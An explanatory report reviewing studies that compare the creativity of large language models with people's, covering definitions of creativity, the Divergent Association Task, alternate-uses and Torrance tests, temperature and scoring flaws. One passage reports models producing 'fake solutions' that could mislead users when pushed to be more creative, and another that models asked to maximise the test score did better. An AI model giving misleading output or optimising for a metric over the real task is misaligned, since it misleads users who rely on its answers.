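# Claims that large language models are highly creative: the evidence and its weaknesses

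## What it means to call a model's output creative

Large language models are programs that write text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from very large amounts of writing. They became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and users soon asked it for stories, slogans, product ideas and unusual uses for a paper clip. Researchers have since given models and people the same creative tasks and compared the results. Some of these researchers, and many headline writers, have described the models as more creative than most people.

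Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023), in *The originality of machines*, reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored in the top 1% for originality on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a commercial test battery often used to identify gifted pupils. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 100 comparisons between models and people and found no significant difference on average. These results can both be right because they rest on different tasks, people and scoring methods. The rest of this report examines how such choices lead to such different answers.

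### New and useful

Most psychologists call a product creative if it is new and valuable in some way. Some describe the value as usefulness, others as effectiveness or fit with the task, but they agree widely enough that this has become "the standard definition", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). A meaningless string of letters can be new without being creative, and Kant remarked that there can be "original nonsense". The requirement of value matters especially with machines, because a computer can produce random novelty without limit.

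An idea can be new to the person who has it or new in all of human history. The philosopher Margaret Boden (1998), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, called the first kind P-creative (P for psychological) and the second H-creative. Newton's calculus was P-creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because Newton did not know of Leibniz's work.

Neither sense fits a language model well. A person's idea can be judged new against that person's earlier ideas. The nearest thing a model has to such a history is its training text, and Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* that outsiders often do not know what went into a commercial model. Checking an idea against all of human history is harder still, so test scorers use a substitute. Guzik and colleagues explain that originality on the Torrance tests means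 the statistical rarity of a response among people who have taken the test. An answer can be rare among test-takers but common on the internet, where a model may have got it.

Some philosophers would change the definition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird would drop the value condition. They argue that an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly may still be creative, though it is no good even as a torture device. Boden also requires the idea to be surprising. Berys Gaut and others insist that an agent must have made the thing, since a snowflake can be new and beautiful without being creative. The choice of definition can therefore settle whether a language model counts as creative before any experiment begins. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) observes that models can arguably match people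 if only the product counts, but that the conclusion reverses if the process and the maker count too. The experiments look at products, so they can show whether readers find a story new and good, but they cannot settle the dispute about agency.

### Potential and achievement

Many tests in this field measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas in answer to an open question, such as what one could do with a brick. Psychologists treat the score as a sign of creative potential. *The Road to Creative Achievement* (Jauk, Benedek and Neubauer, 2013) defines potential as the cognitive ability to generate something new and useful, and distinguishes it from creative achievement, which means actual accomplishments such as a piece of music, a scientific discovery or a book. Potential follows a bell curve, but most people have little creative achievement and a few have a great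 deal.

Researchers disagree about how closely the two go together. Jauk and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that put the correlation at 0.22, which would mean that differences in potential account for about 5% of the differences in achievement. Beaty and Johnson (2020), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, are more confident. They cite moderate to large correlations in several studies, and a follow-up of children who took Torrance's tests and whose scores still predicted creative accomplishment fifty years later. Jauk and colleagues read the same follow-up more narrowly: potential went with personal achievements, while publicly acknowledged ones depended on potential and intelligence in combination. Part of the gap is easy to explain, since achievement also takes motivation, persistence, opportunity and resources, according to *Do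 dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?*

The inference is shakier for a language model because all of this evidence comes from people. A child who thinks of many uses for a brick may also have the curiosity that later leads to a novel. Nobody has shown that a model's list of uses reflects anything comparable, so we cannot assume that a model's score predicts as much as the same score does for a child. Tutone and colleagues go further and call the link between divergent thinking and creativity unproven even in humans. Jay Olson, a psychologist who helped develop a test that asks for ten unrelated words, said in McGill University's *Measuring creativity, one word at a time* that the test measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

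### Three claims in one headline

The claim that AI is more creative than people can mean three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. It can mean that a model's typical output scores higher than a typical person's, that a model's best output matches that of the most creative people, or that a large set of model outputs contains as many different ideas as a large set from people.

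A single study can give different results for average scores, best scores and variety. Dawei Wang and Haipeng Shen of the University of Hong Kong collected answers from 10,000 people, and 200,000 responses from various models, on the task of naming ten words as different from one another as possible. The HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports that people and models both averaged about 79 out of 100. People's scores ranged from about 35 to 95 and the models' from 70 to 85, so people had both the worst scores and the best. When the researchers drew 1,000 words at random from each group, the people's sample contained 577 different words on average and the models' 181. A headline writer could choose "AI equals humans" or "humans beat AI" without misstating any of these figures. The variety result compares thousands of people with a few models that each answered many times. That comparison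 is relevant to concerns about millions of users consulting the same few systems, but it does not show that one model is more repetitive than one person.

In a *Scientific Reports* study by another team, the most creative 10% of people outscored every AI system tested on the same kind of task, according to *Is AI more creative than us?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. Jerbi, one of the researchers, nonetheless warned against a "misleading sense of competition".

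Authors and headline writers do not always make clear which claim they mean. The full title of *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* limits the comparison with humans to divergent thinking tasks, but that qualification is easily lost when others describe the paper. Company statements are less precise. According to the HKU Bulletin, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in 2023 that AI could be creative, and a year later Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said that AI could take over some creative jobs. As reported, Altman's statement specifies no task and no group of people for comparison, so it is hard to test. Murati's is partly about the labour market, where a machine can replace a writer because it is cheaper.

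### Distances, effect sizes and percentiles

To score originality by computer, researchers represent each word's meaning as a word vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm works out from the contexts in which the word occurs. GloVe, a common set of vectors, has 300 numbers for each word, learned from 42 billion words of running text, according to *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance*, a sleep study that used GloVe to score stories. In Beaty and Johnson's example, "hammer" is closer to "nail" than to "tissue". The semantic distance between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

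Suppose the map had two dimensions instead of 300, with hammer at (3, 4), nail at (4, 3) and tissue at (4, −3). The cosine for two words is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their vectors' lengths, which here is 5 × 5 = 25. For hammer and nail, the cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. For hammer and tissue, the cosine is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the distance is 1. The distance between nail and tissue is 0.72, so the average over the three pairs is about 0.59. The score on the ten-word test is the average distance over all pairs of words, multiplied by 100.

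To represent a whole sentence, researchers can add or multiply the vectors of its words, or use a newer kind of model that produces one vector for the entire sentence. When the vectors are added, people who describe an idea in more words tend to get lower distance scores, a known flaw that Beaty and Johnson set out to examine. Distance is also a better guide to novelty than to usefulness. In an earlier experiment that Beaty and Johnson describe, people gave the most distant answers when told to be random, and less distant ones when told to be creative.

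Holzner and colleagues compare groups using Hedges' g, an effect size that divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from its group's mean), with a slight downward correction for small samples. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* reports that people averaged 76.95 on the ten-word test, with a standard deviation of 6.13. A hypothetical model that averaged 80 with the same spread would lead by 3.05 points, an effect size of about 0.50 (3.05 / 6.13). If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly 69% of people would fall below the model's average, but a person who did better than 90% of the others would score about 85. The model would be more creative than people on average, even though many people would score higher than its typical answer.

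The effect size depends on the spread of scores as well as the gap between the averages. If the model's scores were tightly clustered, with a standard deviation of 2, and the two groups stayed equal in size, the combined standard deviation would fall to about 4.6 and the effect size would rise to 0.67, even though neither average had changed. The Hong Kong figures suggest that models' scores do cluster, so a large effect size can partly reflect how similar a model's answers are.

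A percentile ranks a score within a particular group, so its meaning depends on who is in that group. GPT-4's "top 1%" is relative to 2,718 college-level students whose results the test's publisher compiled in 2016. The 99th percentile is also the top of the publisher's scale, so it cannot show how far a score is above those below it.

### Sessions and temperature

A session is a conversation with a model that has no access to earlier ones. Guzik and colleagues opened a new session for each of GPT-4's eight test submissions so that no attempt could draw on a previous one. Many researchers count each session as one "participant", but sessions are only loosely equivalent to people. Eight sessions with identical instructions run the same model, and their answers differ mainly through chance in the choice of words, whereas eight students differ in what they have read and how they grew up.

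Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Before each word or part of a word, the model gives every candidate a score. The program divides the scores by the temperature, takes the exponentials, and divides each by their total to get probabilities. If the only two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring candidate. Guzik and colleagues left GPT-4 at its default temperature, which they report as 0.7.

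People often call temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, the creativity setting. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, by keeping the prompt fixed ("Write a story.") and varying only the temperature, from almost zero to 2. Novelty rose weakly with temperature, while the stories became harder to follow. The standard definition of creativity requires both novelty and quality, so raising the temperature improved the stories slightly on the first criterion and made them worse on the second.

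### The steps behind a claim

Whether a model is found to be creative depends heavily on the task. In the analysis by Holzner and colleagues, models did better than humans at thinking of unusual uses for objects and worse at creative writing. The result also depends on whether researchers score everything the model produced, a few outputs chosen at random, or only the best. Scoring only the best is legitimate. For example, Jauk and colleagues scored only the three ideas that each human participant judged their most creative. But it distorts a comparison when only one side gets to choose, or when nobody discloses the selection.

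The comparison group can be students, paid online volunteers or professional writers, and a model that beats one group may lose to another. Sample sizes range from eight submissions in Guzik and colleagues' study to 200,000 responses in the Hong Kong study. The scoring method can also change the result for the same texts. Tutone and colleagues had people rate 100 human-written and 100 AI-written stories without knowing which were which, and found no significant difference in creativity (3.16 against 3.27 out of 5). A language model judging the same stories gave every AI-written one full marks.

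The last step is generalisation from what the researchers measured to what they or others say about it. Guzik and colleagues said they aimed to assess creative *potential*. In *UM Research*, a news release from Guzik's university, Shimek (2023) quotes him as saying that GPT-4 was "in the top 1% of all human responses", though the comparison group consisted of college students. People also generalise from older models to newer ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which date from 2022 and 2023, account for almost half of the 127 measurements that Holzner and colleagues collected, so their finding of no average difference applies mostly to older systems and does not show how a newer model would do.

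## The ten-word test of unrelated nouns

Two of the largest comparisons of people and language models use the Divergent Association Task (DAT), the ten-word test behind the Hong Kong figures. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* because they wanted a test that needed no human raters. Most people finish it in about a minute and a half, and a program scores each person's words independently of what other participants wrote. This also makes it easy for researchers to run the test on a model hundreds of times.

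### From ten words to a score

Participants have four minutes to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, in all meanings and uses of the words. They may use only single words, and they may not use proper names or technical terms, which would be an easy way to inflate the score. They also may not look around the room for ideas. Olson and colleagues added this rule after pilot participants did so and scored lower, since the objects on a desk tend to be related.

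The program keeps the first seven valid words, so a few typing errors do no harm. Seven words make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. The program looks up each word's GloVe vector, computes the semantic distance for every pair, takes the average and multiplies it by 100:

DAT = (100 / 21) × the sum, over all 21 pairs, of (1 − cosine of the two vectors)

Seven identical words would score 0. The theoretical maximum is 200, but most people score between 65 and 90 and almost nobody passes 100.

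Olson and colleagues print the distances, multiplied by 100, for a few real answers. Bag and shoes are 50 apart, bag and tree 73, and shoes and tree 80. The score for these three words is the average distance, (50 + 73 + 80) / 3, or about 68. Replacing bag with burger, which is 86 from both shoes and tree, raises the score to (86 + 86 + 80) / 3 = 84. A single swap matters less in the real test, where each word appears in only six of the 21 pairs. The participant who wrote these words also named bee, feast and office, and scored 78. Another listed seven parts of the body and scored 50. A list of hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin scored 95.

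### What the score tracks in people

Olson and colleagues compared the DAT with the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), which asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a brick. Among 285 Australian psychology students, DAT scores correlated with originality on the AUT at 0.32, so each accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. That is modest, but the older creativity tests correlated no more strongly with each other. In an online sample of 8,572 people from 98 countries, who took a much shorter AUT, the correlation with originality fell to 0.13. Fifty people took the DAT twice, two weeks apart, and their scores correlated at 0.73.

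In the first study, two raters read 141 students' accounts of how they had chosen their words and kept the 57 who seemed to have followed the instructions without using any strategy. Among those 57, the correlation with originality was 0.50, against 0.32 for the whole group. The groups are small and chance may explain part of the gap. But it makes sense, and matters for machines, that a score is a weaker measure of someone's thinking when that person has found a trick for picking words.

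Like the evidence for other divergent-thinking tests, these correlations come only from studies of people. Psychologists attribute them to how a person's memory links remote ideas, or to the ability to suppress obvious associations. A model might score highly in a quite different way.

### GPT-4 against 100,000 people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people. In this *Scientific Reports* study, the top tenth of people beat every AI system. The participants had taken the DAT on its public website after hearing about it in the news, on social media or from someone they knew. Half were men, the five age groups were equal in size, and about 80,000 came from the United States. The researchers collected 500 answers from each model, each in a new session, with instructions close to the human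 ones, including the rule against looking at objects in one's surroundings.

Of the nine models in the main comparison, only GPT-4 beat the human average. Google's GeminiPro tied with it, and the others scored lower, including GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several leading ones beat the human average, but none matched the average of the top half of people. Olson, a co-author, told the University of Toronto in *AI more creative than most* (2026) that "a big chunk of people" can outperform the models on this task.

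The comparison with the top half is less damaging to the models than it sounds. The researchers chose those people by their DAT scores, then compared their average with the average of *all* of a model's answers. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half averages about 5 points (0.8 standard deviations) above the overall average, and the top tenth about 11 points above it. A model whose typical answer beat three-quarters of all people would still score below the top half's average. A fairer comparison would be between the best tenth of people's answers and the best tenth of a model's.

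Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues changed their emphasis between versions. In the 2024 preprint, they headed part of their discussion "AI outperforms humans on semantic creativity" and wrote in the abstract that models could surpass people in creative writing too. But people's haikus and film synopses scored higher than the models' on the study's main measure, the average semantic distance between the words of a text. In the 2026 version, the corresponding heading says that models surpass the population average but not the most creative people. GPT-4 scored higher on average than the same 100,000 people on the ten-word test in both versions.

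The writing tasks were also meant to show that DAT scores are meaningful for models. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on the DAT and on all three kinds of writing. This is weak support, partly because the team tested only the three models with the highest DAT scores. The team also used a measure of semantic distance to score both the words and the texts, so the two sets of scores would tend to agree. The 2026 version acknowledges that researchers still need to check whether these automatic measures are valid for text written by models.

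### The Hong Kong comparison

*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Wang and Shen, 2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found that people and models both averaged about 79. Its participants came from Asia, North America, Europe and Australia. An earlier draft, *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), reported similar results and concluded from the upper tail of the scores that people collectively have "more creative brilliance" than machines.

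Shen told the HKU Bulletin that the equal averages made sense because models learn from human text. This explanation is doubtful, since the models in these studies all did so, yet their averages differ by many points. Also, most of that text was not written by people trying to name unrelated words. The match at 79 may depend a good deal on which models the team happened to pool.

Pooling is probably the main reason the two studies seem to disagree. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues ranked each model separately, so GPT-4 could stand out, but most of the models in their main comparison scored below the human average and would have lowered a pooled average. The prompts differed too. Wang and colleagues also told models to answer as Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs, or as a member of a demographic group, and scores dropped significantly. The HKU Bulletin gives a single average for all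 the models, so it is unclear whether those runs lowered it.

Human averages also vary between samples. Olson's first sample of students averaged 78.4 and the Hong Kong participants about 79. A smaller study, in which GPT-4 beat 151 people on the DAT and two other tests, had a human average of 76.95. In a pool of 26,585 people from 159 countries and regions, described below, the average was 80.86. These averages span almost 4 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, so a model that scored 79 could be above or below the human average depending on the sample.

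### Changing the score without changing the model

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and its score rose at each step. At 1.5 it averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the people. When they told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rely on words with varied etymology, both scored higher than with the standard instructions. Asking for opposites lowered the scores, since pairs like light and darkness are close in meaning. The team also asked each model simply to list ten words, and every model scored lower than with the standard instructions, so the models were evidently responding to the request for different words.

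Other researchers found less consistent effects. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that randomness raised the scores of other models but not GPT-4's, and made the answers less stable. Their best-known result, that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people, came from greedy search, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero and so should give the same list on every run. The 96% is therefore based on something close to a single list of words. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, tried several temperatures on a range of newer models and found that scores rose in some families and fell in others.

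When Wang and colleagues repeatedly told models to think more creatively, the models began to produce what the researchers call "fake solutions", which could mislead an uninformed user.

An average score also doesn't show how often a model gives the same answer. The word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists. GPT-4, the best scorer in the main comparison, used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of lists. The DAT scores one list at a time, so a model could give one good list 500 times and keep a high average. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reply that GPT-4 repeated itself less at higher temperatures while its score went up, so repeating a few well-chosen words cannot fully explain its scores. They also point out that a model in a new session has no record of its earlier answers.

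### Models released in 2026

Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent large test, reported in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*. They gave the DAT 700 times to each of 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4, ERNIE 5 and Kimi 2.6, and compared the scores with those of the 26,585 people who averaged 80.86. They scored all ten words (45 pairs) instead of seven, so their figures are not exactly comparable with those of the other studies.

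Their main interest was size, measured by a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The curve they fitted is

score = 66.80 + 11.37 L − 2.87 L² + an adjustment for the model's family

where L is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters in billions. For Kimi 2.6, with a trillion parameters, L is 3 and the family adjustment is 8.38, which gives an average of about 83.5. The same coefficients imply averages of about 79 for the two Claude models, 77 for five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.4, and 75 for the two versions of DeepSeek V4. So these newer systems fall on both sides of the human average, and most of the averages are below the 85.6 that GPT-4 reached at high temperature in the earlier study.

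Zhuo and colleagues describe the pattern as diminishing returns, but their curve, taken literally, peaks at L = 11.37 / (2 × 2.87) = 1.98, or about 95 billion parameters, and then declines. The decline calls for some caution, because a curve of this type must turn down somewhere, and tiny models with as few as 14 million parameters help to fix its shape. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, so the researchers used outside estimates, but the flattening remained when they left those two companies out. They suggest several causes, including the training that companies give a model after it has learned from raw text, to make its answers more helpful. Nakajima and colleagues similarly suspect that such training makes answers more fitting and less novel.

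### Scoring high without creativity

A short program with access to the GloVe vectors and a common dictionary could start with any noun, find the noun farthest from it, and then keep adding the noun with the greatest average distance from those already chosen until it had ten. Its score should be close to the scale's practical ceiling, which Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues put at about 110. The program would outscore nearly everyone who has taken the test, though nobody would call it creative.

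For an even cruder comparison, Nakajima and colleagues made 500 lists of ten nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. They used a newer set of vectors than GloVe, which tends to exaggerate the distances of rare words. No model family beat the random lists at any temperature. When they asked the models for ten words that would maximise the DAT score, most families did better than with the normal instructions. Some models seem to have learned enough about the test from their training text to aim for a high score.

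So a high score cannot establish creativity by itself, since chance and a simple search both produce one. Defenders of the test have some good replies. The random lists have an unfair advantage because they draw on WordNet, which contains many of the technical terms that Olson's rules forbid. The language models, unlike the search program, had no access to the scoring vectors. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues stress this, and add that models represent words differently from GloVe. Purpose-built programs can also beat people at arithmetic, yet a teacher can still learn something about a pupil from an arithmetic test.

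The arithmetic reply works for people because Olson's correlations come from people. For a model, we would need to know whether it finds its words more as a person does or more as the search program does, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. GloVe and language models both learn from web pages, so a model may have absorbed much the same statistics that the scoring uses, even though it has no access to GloVe's vectors.

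Nakajima and colleagues propose a corrected version, the Conditional Divergent Association Task, in which a model must name ten words that differ from each other but all relate to a cue. Given "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash offered words including "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The score counts novelty only if the words fit the cue better than random words would, which restores appropriateness, the second half of the standard definition of creativity. Smaller model families generally did best on this test, while more advanced ones chose more fitting but less varied words. The cue requirement stops random lists from scoring well, but a search program that knew the word vectors used for scoring could still learn to satisfy both conditions.

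### Word chains and professional actors

Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, used a different word task, which they expected models were less likely to have seen in training. A model receives a seed word, gives three associations, and extends each into a chain of 20 words. The score is the average semantic distance along the chains, over 110 seed words.

They then compared models with chains that people had produced for a 2019 study. Twenty leading models did about as well as a representative sample of American adults, with no statistically significant difference. Professional actors scored higher than both. Human scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.85 and model scores from 0.69 to 0.83, so people had both the highest and lowest scores, as in the Hong Kong results.

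The actors are better evidence for a human lead than the top tenth in the DAT study, because the researchers picked them by occupation and not by their scores on the test. But actors may have practised free association in improvisation classes, and we do not know whether novelists or engineers would do as well.

Qiu and Hu also provide the best evidence so far that such scores are meaningful for models, because they compare the scores with human preferences. Across 30 models, the ranking on word chains correlated at 0.74 with the creative-writing ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. But the word-chain ranking also correlated at 0.66 with Chatbot Arena's overall ranking and at 0.51 with a test of academic knowledge. With only 30 models, the gap between 0.74 and 0.66 could easily be chance, so the chains may be measuring how capable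 a model is in general.

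## Tests that ask for unusual uses and consequences

Older tests of divergent thinking ask for ideas, which, unlike a list of unrelated words, can be judged useful or useless. The Alternate Uses Task (AUT), which goes back to the American psychologist J. P. Guilford, gives people a few minutes to list as many uses for an object as they can. In the consequences task, people read about an impossible event, such as humans no longer needing sleep, and list what would follow from it.

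The verbal form of the Torrance tests includes an unusual uses task and a consequences task, along with four other activities. The publisher, Scholastic Testing Service, does not release the real prompts, so Guzik and colleagues illustrate the activities with substitutes.

| Activity | What the test-taker does | Sample answer | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Questions | Asks about a picture, such as a dog looking at a front door | Does this dog have an owner? | 25 |
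| Guessing Causes | Guesses what led to the scene | The owner is late from work | 25 |
| Guessing Consequences | Guesses what will happen next | The puppy will be excited when its mother returns | 25 |
| Product Improvement | Improves a product, such as a toy train | Add a drone so that the train can fly | 32 |
| Unusual Uses | Lists uses for an item, such as a paper clip | A makeshift fish-hook | 50 |
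| Just Suppose | Imagines the results of an improbable event, such as all children becoming giants one day a week | Parents would need to order larger clothes | 27 |

Unusual Uses is a standard AUT, and Just Suppose is a consequences task. Guzik's team used only the verbal form of the Torrance tests. Nakajima and colleagues explain that the tests also have a figural form, with exercises such as completing unfinished drawings.

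### Four scores from one list

Suppose someone lists three uses for a brick: "paperweight", "doorstop" and "grind it into sidewalk chalk". Fluency is the number of valid ideas, so the list scores 3. Flexibility is the number of different kinds of idea. A paperweight and a doorstop both hold things in place, so they count as one kind and the list scores 2. Elaboration is the amount of detail, which researchers often measure in words. This list has seven words, or about 2.3 per idea.

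Originality is how unusual the ideas are. According to Shimek, scorers of the Torrance tests use lists of common answers, so they would probably give credit for originality to using a brick as chalk but not to using it as a paperweight. In other studies, human judges rate each idea's originality, often from 1 to 5, or a program computes the semantic distance between the idea and the word "brick".

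Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022), in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, measure flexibility differently. They divide the number of categories by the number of ideas, which gives the brick list a score of 2/3. The choice of measure matters when one side produces far more ideas than the other. Thirty ideas in six categories score higher than five ideas in four categories if only the categories are counted, but lower on the ratio (0.2 against 0.8).

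Fluency and elaboration scores are weak evidence of a language model's creativity. People have to work for each extra idea, whereas a user can get 50 uses from a model instead of five just by asking. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) leaves both scores out of its core measures for this reason.

### Amsterdam students and GPT-3

Stevenson and colleagues compared GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, with 42 students at the University of Amsterdam. The students had two minutes per object to list unusual uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. The researchers asked GPT-3 for uses of the same objects in 144 sessions. They translated the students' Dutch answers into English and removed phrases that could reveal the source of an answer, such as "Use a tin can to". Two trained judges then rated more than 1,600 answers for originality,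 usefulness and surprise, without knowing which came from GPT-3.

The students scored higher on originality and slightly higher on surprise. GPT-3 scored higher on usefulness, by about three times the students' lead in originality. In both groups, the judges tended to rate more original answers as less useful, with correlations of −0.56 for the students and −0.61 for GPT-3. GPT-3 may therefore have favoured usefulness at the expense of originality, a trade-off that people face too. The students were also more flexible on the tin can, the only object for which the team reported flexibility.

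The setup favoured GPT-3 because the team had tried several versions of the model, with various prompts and settings, and kept the combination that worked best, while the students got only minimal instructions. Translation may also have removed some subtleties from the students' answers. Stevenson and colleagues thought it was only a matter of time before GPT-3 caught up on this task.

### GPT-4 takes the Torrance test

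The next year, Guzik and colleagues reported that GPT-4 outscored most people. They entered the Torrance instructions into ChatGPT word for word and collected eight complete submissions. For comparison, they tested 24 students, aged 20 to 31, from entrepreneurship and finance courses. They ranked all the scores against the publisher's norms for college-level students.

ChatGPT could not process images at the time, so the researchers described the pictures in the first three activities in simple words. The students had a time limit, while ChatGPT was limited only by the test's cap on the number of answers. Research assistants copied out ChatGPT's answers by hand, and the publisher's scorers marked them together with the students' booklets. The scorers did not know that AI was involved, which removes one common source of bias.

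All eight of GPT-4's submissions reached the 99th percentile for both fluency and originality. The students averaged the 61st percentile for fluency and the 59th for originality, though some of them also reached the 99th. For flexibility, GPT-4 averaged the 97th percentile and the students the 57th.

The missing time limit probably accounts for much of the fluency result, and fluency affects originality. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, note that the two scores tend to rise together, since a longer list has more chances to include something unusual. For example, if a quarter of each test-taker's ideas on Just Suppose were original, a student with eight ideas would earn two points for originality. A model that reached the maximum of 27 ideas would earn almost seven, although its ideas were no more likely to be original.

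But that cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's ideas also scored better individually. On the Just Suppose task, the scorers counted 95% of its answers as original, compared with 24% of the students' answers.

GPT-4's advantage in flexibility was much less consistent. Neither of the two statistical tests found a significant difference from the students on Guessing Causes, Guessing Consequences or Product Improvement, and only one did on Asking Questions and Unusual Uses. Yet GPT-4 gave significantly more ideas in every activity, so in several of them its longer lists seem to have covered about as many categories as the students' lists. The students might well have scored higher there on the ratio that Stevenson's team used. With only eight submissions, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

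### Matching the number of ideas

Kent Hubert, Kim Awa and Darya Zabelina of the University of Arkansas addressed the fluency problem in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (2024). They paid 151 adults in the United States to list uses for a fork and a rope, and consequences of humans no longer needing sleep and of humans walking on their hands, with three minutes for each. They then paired each person with a GPT-4 session and told it to match that person's number of valid ideas. People and GPT-4 both averaged about seven uses per object and between five and six consequences per scenario.

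The study measured originality only as semantic distance from the prompt, using GloVe vectors. It also included the ten-word test.

| Prompt | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Rope | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| No more sleep | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Walking on hands | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Ten-word test | 76.95 | 84.56 |

GPT-4 scored higher than people on every prompt, but the choice of object affected scores about as much as whether GPT-4 or a person answered. People averaged 0.11 higher for the fork than for the rope, and GPT-4's lead over people on the rope was also 0.11. With other objects, its lead might have been much larger or smaller.

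Semantic distance is a poor guide to usefulness, and Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's ideas could be "vastly inferior" in feasibility or appropriateness. The AUT instructions may have encouraged such ideas, since they allowed both people and GPT-4 to give silly or impractical ones.

GPT-4 also wrote much longer answers than people did, averaging 15.45 words against 3.38 on the AUT and 38.69 against 5.45 on the consequences task. The extra length counted as greater elaboration. But to match GPT-4 on the consequences task, a person would have had to type about 210 words in three minutes, or 70 words a minute without a pause to think. GPT-4's prompt for that task also included the question "What problems might this create?", which people did not see.

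There is also a mistake in the printed statistics. An F value compares the differences between group averages with the spread of scores within the groups, and two separate experiments would almost never produce the same one to two decimal places. The paper prints the same three F values, 622.10, 584.50 and 113.80, for the AUT and for the consequences task. The averages and standard deviations make it possible to check which task they belong to. For two groups of equal size,

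F = (difference between the averages)² / (average variance × 2 / n)

where n is the number of scores in each group, here about 302. On the AUT, people averaged 0.735 over the two objects and GPT-4 averaged 0.815. The average variance is 0.0015, so F is about 640, close to the printed 622.10. On the consequences task the averages were 0.67 and 0.72 and the average variance was 0.00165, which gives about 230. The printed values therefore fit the AUT, and they seem to have ended up in the other paragraph by accident.

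GPT-4 still clearly leads on the consequences task after this correction. The reported difference between the two scenarios (F = 584.50) mostly disappears, since people averaged 0.67 on both. The paper's t-tests for that task also imply 623 sets of answers, which is 19 more than 151 people and 151 GPT-4 sessions could have given by answering two scenarios each.

GPT-4 again repeated itself heavily on the ten-word test. "Elephant" appeared 98 times in its 151 lists, while the most common word among people, "dog", appeared 28 times. Based on the paper's counts, people used 748 different words and GPT-4 only 317. GPT-4 also often chose abstract nouns, such as "freedom" and "philosophy", while people mostly named things they could see, such as "car" and "tree". Hubert and colleagues suggest that this mixture of abstract and concrete words may have inflated GPT-4's score.

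### Human judges and a longer creative process

GPT-4 has also outscored people when human raters, rather than semantic distance, measured novelty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, gave the AUT to 100 people in China and ran 100 sessions each with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, matching the number of ideas. Raters found all three models' ideas more novel than the human ones, by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They found people's ideas more appropriate than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not significantly different from GPT-4o's. In 2022, by contrast, the Amsterdam judges had rated people's ideas more original and GPT-3's more useful. The three newer models also covered more categories than people did, which GPT-3 had not.

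Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models arrive at ideas the way people do. When asked for associations with a given word, the models gave answers closer to it than people did. The team takes this as a sign that the models reach unusual uses by many small steps rather than by leaps. However, the instructions asked for "relevant" associations, so staying close to the word was a reasonable way to do the task.

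Another experiment used picture puzzles in which the position of the words gives the answer. For example, the word "ground" above the word "London" means "London Underground". GPT-4o solved more of these than people did. When the researchers offered four possible answers to such puzzles and asked which explained the picture most creatively, GPT-4o did much worse than people. They conclude that it had solved the original puzzles by reasoning from what it already knew, without seeing the problem in a new way. The wording of that question could also explain the poor result, because the correct answer to a puzzle is not obviously the most creative one.

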